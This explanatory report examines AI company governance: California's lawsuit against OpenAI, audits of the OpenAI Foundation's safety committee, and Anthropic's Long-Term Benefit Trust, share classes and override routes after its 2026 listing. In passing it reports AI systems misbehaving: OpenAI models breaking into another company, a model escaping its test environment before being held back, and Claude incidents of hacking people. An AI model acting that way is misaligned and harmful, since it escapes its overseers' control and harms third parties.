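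The fines may be small. Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000. A judge might count violations differently, such as by the number of customers misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices under court order, and either could cost far more than the fines.

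OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards, and said the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling and says it answered his subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. If his account is right, neither the subpoenas nor the regular meetings the 2025 memorandum requires gave him full details of the incidents.

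The case is at its earliest stage, and no court has ruled on the allegations. Bonta repeated in his 22 November newsletter that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

Forty-two state attorneys general are conducting a separate inquiry into OpenAI's user safety, data practices and child protection, Stan reported in June 2026 in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*. OpenAI says it is cooperating.

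### The critics' report card and OpenAI's own account

A year after the recapitalization, a coalition's *OpenAI Report Card* judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It also accused the company of dropping safety from its mission statement and dismantling its safety teams.

The card comes from a campaign, probably EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that asked Bonta to reassess the Foundation's governance and commission an independent valuation of its assets, according to the Economic Security Project. The card states that it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit, so a good grade was unlikely. Its summary also suggests that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but the details below spread the closures over roughly two years, longer than the new structure has existed.

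Not For Private Gain is critical of OpenAI too, but its September audit is more useful because it assesses each of 20 commitments to the attorneys general separately. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed compliant" on eight, mostly because it had found no public evidence of a breach. It rated OpenAI potentially noncompliant on three: the mission-only rule, the resources the company owes the Foundation, and the independence of most directors. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due, though Paul Christiano's appointment has since met one of them.

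OpenAI's account is most believable where it embarrasses the company, which wrote that the attack "should never have occurred" and published a timeline of the warnings it had missed. OpenAI has less reason to be frank about its motives for pausing, and the gap between 27 and 80 incidents, if Bonta's figures are right, suggests that it did not disclose everything. It also did not explain what the Foundation contributed, which is the critics' main question.

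### Why the public record is hard to read

A committee that works well might leave little public evidence of it. If Kolter called an executive to ask for another week of tests, and the executive agreed, neither would have any reason to announce it. The public knows about the committee's two formal requests only because Musk sued OpenAI and the case went to trial.

The silence is still some evidence that the committee did nothing, though far from proof. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks the committee is equally likely to have influenced four company decisions or none, and that each intervention has a 20% chance of becoming public. The chance that all four stay hidden is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. After hearing of none, the observer should lower the probability that the committee was active from 50% to about 29%.

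The pauses are also weak evidence that the Foundation restrained the company, because investors might well have wanted them to limit lawsuits and keep staff. OpenAI's models had broken into another company, regulators were investigating, and a stock market listing was approaching. Siddiqui also mentions employee resignations and public warnings from former researchers. If executives stopped training for these reasons, they were protecting the company's value, and their decision doesn't show that the Foundation could make them give value up.

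The committee may still have influenced the executives. Christiano joined the Foundation's board eleven days before the September pause began, and the executives may have acted early because they expected the committee to object. But the timing would look the same if they had never thought about the committee. To tell which happened, outsiders would need dated records of what the committee knew, what it asked for and whether the executives had already agreed. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish much of this. California's lawsuit might also reveal some of it, since the Foundation is a defendant and may have to hand over its records.

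## How does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust work?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, it cannot hold back a model itself and must act through the directors it elects. In November 2024 the trustees gained the right to elect a majority of the board, but they didn't fill those seats until April 2026. The public could not read the agreement that governs the trust until October 2026, and critics suspected that shareholders could easily overrule the trust.

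### A trust instead of a controlling charity

Anthropic planned something like the trust almost from the start. Its 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would not elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime Anthropic and outside lawyers looked for weaknesses in the design. The result was a Delaware purpose trust with seats for five voting trustees. A Delaware trust institution also serves as administrative trustee. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, explain that this trustee's narrow role is to keep the trust under Delaware's law and courts.

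The trust's power comes from Anthropic's Class T stock. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the company's charter by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, the trust held 1,000 of these shares until an amendment in September 2026 merged them into one. In 2023 the shares carried a very small financial claim. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives Class T no economic rights and no vote on general stockholder matters, so the trust can use its share only to elect and remove directors.

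Anthropic thought that being a public benefit corporation was not enough, because its directors would still answer only to stockholders. It therefore created the trust as what it called "a different kind of stockholder", with votes but no interest in the share price. Directors chosen by the trust have less reason to fear other stockholders.

According to Anthropic's lawyers, the founders thought safety and commercial success went together, because Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. The trust has the same purpose as the company, which is to combine profit with the mission and the interests of those affected. A controlling charity like OpenAI's would have had to put its charitable purpose first, although neither the lawyers' account nor Anthropic's 2023 announcement makes this comparison. A mixed purpose suits founders who don't think profit conflicts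 with the mission, but it also gives trustees a defensible reason to side with investors.

The trust avoids one of the OpenAI Foundation's problems because it doesn't hold a $167 billion fortune that shrinks when the company slows down. But the lawyers relied on Delaware's statute for noncharitable trusts, so Anthropic probably also avoided the kind of supervision that let two attorneys general bargain with OpenAI.

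### How trustees get and keep their seats

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees now choose their own successors, which Morley and colleagues compare to how directors of a nonprofit hospital are replaced. Before choosing, the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. Investors have no vote, so they cannot fill the trust with sympathetic people, but no one else outside the trust can correct a group that keeps choosing people who think alike.

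Each term lasts one year, so that trustees regularly reconsider whether their colleagues should stay. This makes it easy to drop someone who does little work. It also means a trustee who annoys the others, perhaps by objecting to a profitable model, could lose their seat within a year.

Trustees may not own Anthropic shares. Neither the 2023 announcement nor the lawyers' account gives their pay. Pay matters less to their independence than equity would, but a trustee who depended on a large annual fee would have some reason to avoid conflict.

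The prospect of a later job at the company could have the same effect. In January 2026, Anthropic announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, as a trustee (Anthropic, 2026). He left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026). Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced Cuéllar as a trustee. But a ban on owning shares does little to address the conflict of interest of a trustee who hopes to become an executive. A waiting period between the two roles would be a simple fix.

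### The current trustees

Cuéllar's departure left two seats empty. Anthropic announced a new trustee for one of them on 21 October 2026, which brought the trust to four members:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and is the only one of the first five trustees still serving.
- Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, through the global financial crisis, and joined the trust in July 2026.
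- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist who helped show that the universe's expansion is accelerating. He was the university's dean of science for six years and advises the US government on defence and technology.

None of the four current trustees made a career in AI safety research. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, then head of the Alignment Research Center, and Jason Matheny, chief executive of the research organisation RAND. Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano left in April 2024 for the US government's AI Safety Institute, and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The other two original trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, came from a development charity and the effective altruism movement. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

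There is a case for trustees with governance experience, since they judge directors and executives. Bernanke has more experience than almost anyone of making unpopular decisions while markets are falling, and Stubbs knows how to question evidence. Bernanke has also endorsed a book that warns superhuman AI could kill everyone. But if Anthropic's executives disputed their own testers' estimate of a risk, a trustee who has worked on such estimates could ask where the difference comes from. The present trustees would probably need someone else to explain it, and most of the people best placed to do so work for Anthropic or its rivals. The remaining vacancy is an obvious chance to appoint someone who has worked on these estimates.

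### Advance notice without a veto

Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. Examples that loops found in the charter include transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Selling access to a new model transfers neither, so the trustees may have to learn about it some other way.

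In an early version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, Anthropic also promised to share the results of its risk tests promptly with the trust. A designated staff member would report to the trust each quarter on how well the company was following the policy (quoted in Stein-Perlman, 2024, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*). Such reports don't depend on the trustees knowing what to ask for, as the right to request information does. However, Anthropic can rewrite its own policy, whereas the notice rights are in the charter.

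Anthropic called the notice rights "protective provisions". Venture capitalists normally use that phrase for decisions a company may not take without their consent, so it can suggest more power than notice rights give. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. Neither Anthropic's description nor the reading by loops supports that, except indirectly. The one direct veto that loops found, in the charter as it stood before the listing, protected the trust itself by requiring its consent before anyone could convert its Class T share into ordinary stock.

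The trustees could therefore stop a transfer, or the release of a dangerous model, only through the directors. They could not remove Dario Amodei from the board, because other shareholders elect him. But the board chooses the chief executive, so directors elected by the trust could dismiss him from that job if they had the votes.

### From one seat to four

The trust's share of the board was supposed to grow as time passed and Anthropic raised more money, from one of five seats to two and then three. It was supposed to reach a majority within four years in any case. Anthropic chose a gradual increase because it wanted room to correct mistakes in an untested design. It also suspected that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that outsiders need more protection as the company's effects on them grow.

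The right to elect directors arrived well before the directors did:

| Date | What the trust could elect | Directors it had chosen |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | One of five | Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent |
| July 2024 | Two of five | Kreps |
| November 2024 | Three of five | Kreps |
| May 2025 | A majority | Kreps and Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix |
| February 2026 | A majority | Kreps, Hastings and, apparently, Chris Liddell, a former White House official |
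| April 2026 | Four of seven | Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis |
| After 22 May 2026 | Four of seven | Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, with one seat empty |

Liddell's entry is uncertain because Anthropic's announcement of his appointment did not say who had appointed him. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust were now a majority. Some readers of Stein-Perlman's post thought Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei, the company's president, and not Liddell. Stein-Perlman recalled that her seat had passed to the trust in November 2024 and that the trustees had left her in it. In October 2026, loops attributed her seat to the common shareholders, which leaves Liddell as the trust's fourth appointee. Either way, the count is four of seven, but a majority that included the company's president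 would have been a much weaker check on its executives.

Anthropic kept its promise of a majority within four years, but about seventeen months passed between the date when the trust could elect that majority and the announcement that it had one. The trustees could have filled the seats at any time, and the delay left them with fewer directors who knew the company. For a year, Kreps was the only director the trust had chosen. A director who joins in the middle of a dispute has to learn the facts from the executives whose judgement is in question.

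Two trustees left early in the phase-in, which may explain some of the delay. Good candidates are also hard to find, because many people who understand AI companies run businesses that buy from them, sell to them or compete with them. Kreps resigned in May 2026, presumably over a conflict of interest, according to loops.

His empty seat left the trust's directors without a majority. With all seven seats filled, the trust's four directors can outvote the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred shareholders elected. With six directors, a disagreement along those lines ends three to three, and under the charter that loops read, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties. He could not have done this in a vote where he had a conflict of interest, as he surely would over his own dismissal, but a tied motion to dismiss him would presumably have failed anyway. The trustees were entitled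 to a majority, but by leaving the seat open they gave the deciding vote to the executive they were meant to oversee. The seat was still empty on 7 October, when loops urged them to fill it.

This calculation assumes that directors vote with whoever elected them, but they may not. Hastings or Narasimhan might think a release is safe when the trustees do not, and the trustees would then have to decide whether to remove a respected chief executive or founder over the disagreement. The trust's influence probably depends more on whom it appoints than on any threat to remove them.

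The directors the trust chose hold important positions. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, names Hastings as lead independent director and Narasimhan and Liddell as the members of the board's safety and risk committee. But because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuses it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

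### The unpublished agreement

For three years, outsiders had to judge the trust from descriptions by Anthropic and its lawyers. Stein-Perlman, who tracked the safety practices of AI companies, objected in 2024 that these descriptions left out the most important facts. Anthropic had not said how large a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, or when the trust would gain each board seat. The public could not tell whether a few large investors could abolish the trust if it did something they disliked.

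Stein-Perlman accepted that some outside power to overrule the trustees might be sensible, but objected that Anthropic kept citing the trust as proof that it could put safety before profit while withholding the agreement that would let people verify this. Stein-Perlman could think of no good reason to keep the percentages private unless they were embarrassing, and suggested that Anthropic could at least let an auditor read the agreement and report on it.

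Secrecy is poor evidence that the Trust is weak, because private companies seldom publish their shareholder agreements, whether or not the terms are embarrassing. The complaint about secrecy is much stronger, because the wording of a trust agreement determines who wins a dispute, and Anthropic was citing this agreement as a reason for public confidence.

Anthropic did answer part of the criticism. Brian Israel, a lawyer at the company, told a journalist in 2024 that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares, so they could not elect directors and their shares would not count towards a supermajority. The same was true of the Series B shares, many of which the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had bought. Israel's answer addressed the most serious concern, that Amazon and Google could together abolish the trust, but he did not reveal who held the voting shares.

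### Thresholds of 75% and 85%

The percentages emerged later. Longterm Wiki (2026), a reference site that uses AI to check its entries against sources, put the threshold for changing the arrangement at 75% of the eligible voting power until November 2025, excluding Class T and non-voting preferred shares. The arrangement could also be changed by an alternative route that depended on majorities of founders' and preferred stock. A second entry on the site put the threshold at 85% from November 2025, a year after the trust had gained its full share of the board.

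The increase made the trust considerably safer from that kind of vote. At 75%, shareholders needed just over a quarter of the eligible votes to block a change, and at 85% they needed only a little over 15%. Excluding non-voting shares from the count made the trust less safe. If Amazon and Google together held 25% of the company in non-voting shares, an invented figure, and every other share had one vote, 85% of the eligible votes would be about 64% of all shares. How hard that was to reach depended on how many votes belonged to founders and employees who wanted to keep the trust, which outsiders did not know.

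It was also unclear which document contained the rule letting other shareholders override the trust. Morley and colleagues had said that one set of amendment procedures applied to the charter, the trust agreement and the contracts between the trust and the company. But loops found no such rule in the charter after its September 2026 amendment, and concluded that any such rule had to be in the trust agreement. The charter also referred to a separate voting agreement that loops could not find publicly, so loops could not rule out that it obliged the trustees to appoint directors in a particular way.

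Anthropic published the trust agreement when it filed for its stock market listing on 26 October 2026, more than three years after announcing the trust. The 33 exhibits also included five charter and bylaw documents, an agreement among the founders, an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The old percentages matter much less under the structure Anthropic designed for the listing. That structure includes the founders' Class F share and new rules that, as Mowshowitz reads them, let the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

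## Who can overrule the trust since Anthropic's 2026 stock market listing?

Anthropic's co-founders and employees can probably overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust if they act together, but outside investors almost certainly cannot do so without them. The trust kept its right to elect four of the seven directors after the November 2026 listing, but the listing also gave the seven co-founders a majority of the general shareholder vote and gave employees a separate vote on a few matters. Insiders are therefore best placed to undo a costly decision by the trust's directors, and most of them probably own shares that would lose value because of that decision.

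### Five classes of shares

Many companies list with more than one class of shares, usually so that founders can keep most of the votes. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class. Anthropic has five, three of which carry votes but no claim on profits.

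| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits | What ends or converts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote while Class F exists | Yes | Nothing |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None | The holder loses it on joining a competitor |
| F | The Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None | Fewer than three co-founders remain in the LLC for 90 days |
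| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A | Becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None | No expiry date |

### Three seats for the founders, four for the trust

The general vote elects three directors. Before counting their Class A shares, the founders have 50.1% of that vote, enough to win even if every other shareholder opposes them. Each of the seven co-founders also owns about 240 million Class A shares, for a total of 1.68 billion. At $83 a share, a valuation of $1.5 trillion implies about 18 billion shares, of which perhaps 12 billion are Class A. The founders own 14% of those, which adds about seven percentage points and gives them roughly 57% of the general vote.

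The investors who bought 1.127 billion shares in the offering have less than 5% of that vote and no vote on the other four seats. Anthropic warned them in its prospectus, which Lichtenberg quotes, that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust and the Founder LLC can together elect every director. It also warns against adding the founders' 50.1% to the trust's seats, because the two figures measure different votes.

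Neither the founders nor the trust can take the other's board seats. If the founders filled their three seats with people who wanted to release a dangerous model immediately, the trust's four directors could still outvote them. But the founders can block some things the trust's directors might want, such as selling Anthropic to a more cautious rival, because under Delaware law a merger generally needs both the board's approval and a stockholder vote.

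The trust's majority of four seats out of seven is also less secure than it appears. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports, citing the final prospectus, that the trust needs an additional approval to fill one of the four. Anyone who can withhold that approval can keep the seat empty, even if they can't choose who fills it. The other six directors could then split three to three, as they could after Jay Kreps resigned in May, and a motion to delay a release would fail on a tied vote.

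How much this matters depends on who can withhold the approval. Founders with that power would have something close to a veto over the trust's majority, while independent directors would be giving something more like a second opinion on a candidate.

### When the founders disagree or leave

The members of the Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. While all seven remain, any four can decide how to cast the Class F votes. If no majority agrees, the votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

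Suppose one founder has left and the other six split evenly between two candidates for the board. If Class A holders favour one candidate by 70% to 30%, the Class F votes split in the same proportion, and that candidate wins with 70% of the total. The founders' tie thus lets ordinary shareholders decide the election, which they normally cannot do.

The Class F share ends once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, the remaining founders control the full 50.1%, even if others leave and Anthropic sells new shares. If only three founders remained, two would be a majority and could fill three of the seven board seats.

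After Class F ends, Class A holders will elect those three directors, but probably not all at once. KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms. If each group included one of the three seats, an investor would need to win three annual elections to fill them all, and would still face four directors chosen by the trust. This is presumably why Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

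### Ways to change or end the trust

The founders cannot abolish the trust with their majority of the general vote alone. Delaware law generally gives a class of shares its own vote on a charter amendment that would harm its special rights, and the trust owns the only Class T share. Before the listing, the charter that loops read required both the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other share classes to convert the Class T share.

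The founders might get round this by merging Anthropic into a new company whose charter has no Class T share, since Delaware law does not automatically give every class a separate vote on a merger. But the directors would have to approve the merger first, and the trust elects most of them, so the founders would need the support of at least one director the trust elected.

The trust agreement is probably easier to change. Before the listing, a supermajority of stockholders, reportedly 85% of the eligible votes, could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Fortune (2026) called investors' power to terminate it a "kill switch".

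Outside shareholders would struggle to overrule the trust this way now, even if the 85% rule still applied unchanged after the listing. If only Class A votes counted, opponents would need a little over 15% to block a change. The founders have about 14%, and employees' shares could easily supply the rest. If Class F votes counted too, outside shareholders could never have more than 49.9% of the vote.

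Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T share disappears or passes to someone who isn't committed to the mission. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". That protection is weak, because those provisions let directors favour the public but rarely require them to.

A slower way to weaken the trust would be to influence who sits on it. Trustees choose their own successors, but Zinner reports that they must first notify the board's nominating and governance committee, which includes Daniela Amodei. The committee can try to talk them out of a candidate, but the notice requirement alone does not let it refuse one.

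### Founders and employees against the trust

Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees". The general vote has no effect on the trust's seats, so they would need a special procedure. Descriptions of the employees' Class E stock suggest that one exists.

Anthropic's registration statement limits Class E to "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as specified protections. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the employees' stock would break ties on some corporate issues. A tie-breaker is useful only if two other parties can disagree, and the obvious candidates are the founders and the trust.

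Mowshowitz's reading is therefore probably right, but it means the founders need the employees' support, because the trust keeps its powers if they side with the trustees. This makes the employees the trust's main protection against the founders, an odd position for people the trust's directors are supposed to oversee.

It would also be a different kind of safeguard from the one the trust's designers described. Morley and colleagues expected that the supermajority needed to change the trust would grow as the trustees gained power, so an override would require agreement from more of the company's owners. But founders and employees could agree on a change that most owners opposed.

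They could take away the trust's power over the board. They could not directly reverse a decision about a model, because directors make that decision.

### An example of an override

Suppose the four directors elected by the trust vote to hold back a dangerous model for six months, and the other three vote to release it. Suppose also that the trust loses its right to elect directors if the Class F votes and a majority of the Class E votes both favour removing it. This rule is invented, because Mowshowitz's summary gives no figure for the employee majority that an override needs. In this example, 6,000 employees have one Class E vote each.

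Suppose the trust's side has delayed a model that five of the seven founders want to release. Five founders are enough to cast the Class F votes for a change that takes away the trust's seats. The change passes if 3,001 employees join them, but if only 2,999 do, the trust keeps its seats and the delay stands. If it passes, 3,006 people will have overruled the trust, with no say for Amazon, Google or the public shareholders.

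Suppose that three founders favour the change, three oppose it and one abstains. If the usual rule for disagreements applied, the Class F votes would split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Class A shareholders who wanted the extra $20 billion from an early release might vote 80% in favour, and so most Class F votes would also be in favour. Outside investors would then have supplied the founders' half of the override, although the structure is meant to limit those investors' influence.

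Winning the vote would not by itself let the founders release the model. Someone would still have to remove four directors, elect replacements and hold a board meeting, and the trustees might go to court. This could easily take much of the six months, so the founders might do better to wait out a single delay. An override is more useful against a trust that keeps refusing. It could also work as an unspoken threat, since trustees who expect to lose the vote may not want to provoke it.

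Employees could vote either way. Many are paid partly in shares and would lose money from a delay. But some joined because of the mission, and the people who ran the tests would be hard to persuade that a 1% risk is really 0.1%. Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote, whereas OpenAI's employees in 2023 could only threaten to leave. Rijo found a rule in the exhibits that employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor, so researchers who moved to a rival because they thought Anthropic was being reckless would give up their votes on the trust.

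### Large investors without votes

Amazon and Google have no general vote at Anthropic because they hold its Class N stock. According to Zinner, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's outstanding stock after the offering and Google owned 13.4%, before the underwriters' extra shares slightly diluted those stakes. Their combined stake was about three times the founders' roughly 9%, and would make them formidable in any contested election if every share had one vote.

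Alongside the public offering, Anthropic privately sold $26 billion of Class N stock to Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and a subsidiary of the chip maker TSMC. Five of the seven already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners, so if Anthropic slowed down, they might lose money both as shareholders and as suppliers. Their new shares don't let them vote against a delay.

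Class N shares generally become voting stock when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, but this would not help Amazon or Google, because the buyer would hold the votes. Those votes would be only part of the 49.9% while Class F exists, but they could strongly affect the election of three directors once it ends.

Suppliers may have more influence through their contracts, which govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, so a delay that reduced revenue might also reduce the money available to survive it. Zinner cautions that having such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

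The listing's share structure gives Amazon and Google no vote, so it protects the trust well against impatient outside shareholders. It does less about the financial interests of the seven founders, who hold a majority of the votes. Anthropic's filing calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," KSL reports, and they may be. But each held roughly $20 billion of stock at the offering price and would lose a fortune if the share price fell.

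### The founders' pledges

The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock. A co-founder who now has 240 million shares would keep 48 million, worth about $4 billion at the offering price. A 10% fall in the share price would then cost that founder $400 million instead of $2 billion. The incentive to avoid a fall would be much weaker, though the loss would still be nearly 300 times Dario Amodei's annual salary.

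When the founders give away their shares may matter more than what percentage they give. A founder who plans to donate shares in ten years has the full stake at risk until then, and nobody can legally enforce the promise. The seven founders sold 23.65 million shares in the offering for just under $2 billion, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). That is about 1.4% of their holdings, so their wealth still depends almost entirely on Anthropic's share price.

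The founders would not lose control by giving shares away. Lichtenberg reports that a founder could donate 98% of their stock and still have a say in how the LLC votes. If all seven fulfilled their pledges and sold no other shares, they would own less than 2% of the company and keep 50.1% of the general vote.

Shareholders usually have reason to dislike that combination, because the people in charge no longer share most of the losses. It could be an advantage at a company that might have to accept losses for the public's sake. A founder who had already given away most of their stock would be closer to the position of a trustee, who owns none.

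Rijo found two irrevocable proxies in the exhibits that also let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charitable shareholders. Those votes add little to the founders' power while Class F guarantees them a majority. They could decide a close election after Class F ends, or if the founders disagree and the Class F votes follow Class A.

### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic has also set stock aside for a Public Benefit Fund. According to Lichtenberg, the fund received 846.8 million Class N shares, about a twentieth of the company. At the offering price they are worth $70 billion, half the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake at the end of 2025. But the fund has none of the Foundation's power. It doesn't appoint directors, and its shares carry no general vote. It also belongs to Anthropic, so it can't act as an independent check on the people who run the company.

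The fund creates a smaller version of the Foundation's conflict of interest. A 10% fall in the share price would take $7 billion from money meant for the public's benefit, and a director who wanted to release the dangerous model could cite that loss to argue that waiting would hurt the public. The argument would be weak if release carried a 1% chance of $5 trillion in damage, since the expected damage would be $50 billion. It might seem stronger to a board if executives put the chance at 0.1%, because the expected damage would then be $5 billion, less than the fund stood to lose.

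## Has the trust changed any decision at Anthropic?

The trust has changed who sits on Anthropic's board, but it is much less clear whether it has changed what the company does. The most specific claim, from press accounts with unnamed sources, is that trustees encouraged a limited release of a model called Mythos. There is no known case of the trustees making Anthropic do something its executives opposed. The company has given up time and money for safety more than once, but its executives presented those decisions as their own.

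### Advice on Mythos

Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust that controls its board* that the trustees elect directors and also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially about AI's risks and its effects on society. Encouraging a limited release of Mythos would fit that role, so the account is plausible. But it does not establish whether the executives already wanted a limited release before the trustees spoke, in which case the trustees only agreed with them.

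The executives did have reasons of their own. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, writes that Anthropic once held back a model, presumably Mythos, after it escaped its test environment. In October 2026, Dario Amodei also listed the Mythos delay among the choices that cost Anthropic commercially, in reply to criticism of the company from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. As summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the list also includes strict filters on biology questions, support for a California safety law and a refusal to sell to companies based in China, but does not mention the trust. Amodei was defending the company's choices rather than its structure, so the omission is only weak evidence that the trust had little to do with them.

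Two other descriptions of the trust are more general and don't identify a decision that would have gone differently without it. When Ben Bernanke joined in July, Anthropic (2026) said the trust provides "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Bilanz credits it with enormous influence over the company. Both descriptions are consistent with the trust's power to elect four of seven directors.

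Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress towards its mission under five headings and closes with a commentary from the trust. Anthropic plans to publish such a report every year, so trustees who disagreed with the executives could regularly say so in public. The commentary is the strongest evidence of influence if it describes a particular request and what the executives did about it. General approval of the company's direction would be weak evidence, particularly in a document that the company publishes. In her foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith", and it seems fair to apply the same standard to the trust.

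### The abandoned commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules, used to commit the company to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks, whatever its competitors did. The third version, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. Calvin put the change on his list of complaints, and Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility.

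The 2024 version of the policy required Anthropic's board to consult the trust before changing it, so the trustees should at least have had a chance to comment. One might have expected a trust created for extreme events to object, but the trustees' view apparently never became public. They were also poorly placed to insist, because they had not yet filled enough of their board seats to have a majority.

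They may have agreed with the change. There is a serious argument that one company should not promise to stop alone. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, illustrates it with rough numbers. In the example, advanced AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it first and 60% if a rival does. If Anthropic stops and the rival carries on, the chance of a good outcome falls by 20 percentage points.

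The argument depends on those two numbers, and the people best placed to estimate them have billions of dollars at stake in the answer. The numbers may also depend on Anthropic's choice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that by racing to build superintelligence Anthropic induces others to race too. If rivals would take more care without competition from Anthropic, stopping might raise the 60%. Trustees without shares are well suited to press executives on this, and it would be useful to know whether they did.

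The rewrite also made the trustees' job harder. Before, they could point to a written commitment and ask why the company was not following it, but now they would have to argue that their judgement of the risk is better than the executives'. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That may well be sincere, but it leaves the company's leaders to judge whether AI can be built safely.

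Calvin had other complaints that a watchful overseer might have raised first. Anthropic wrote a second, weaker set of rules to supplement the policy, and these included nothing binding on how it uses models internally. It also told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude had hacked people were best understood as resulting from a misconfiguration, and later corrected the letter. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter better. There is no public sign that the trustees asked for the correction, though they may have done so privately.

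### The Pentagon and the stock market listing

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Amodei includes this clash on his list of costly choices. In Mowshowitz's summary, the trust has no role in this or anything else on the list, though any advice the trustees offered may have stayed private.

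The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic's executives will sometimes refuse an important customer, but they wanted to refuse, so it tells us little about the trust's influence. The refusal may also have had some benefit for investors. Amodei writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and a company that competes for scarce researchers can profit from such a reputation.

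Going public was a more direct test of the trust's purpose, because it brought in shareholders who expect returns. On the day trading began, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, asked who can say no when commercial pressure conflicts with the mission. The trust probably could not when Anthropic filed confidentially on 1 June, because the trust's directors had lost their board majority ten days earlier, when Jay Kreps resigned.

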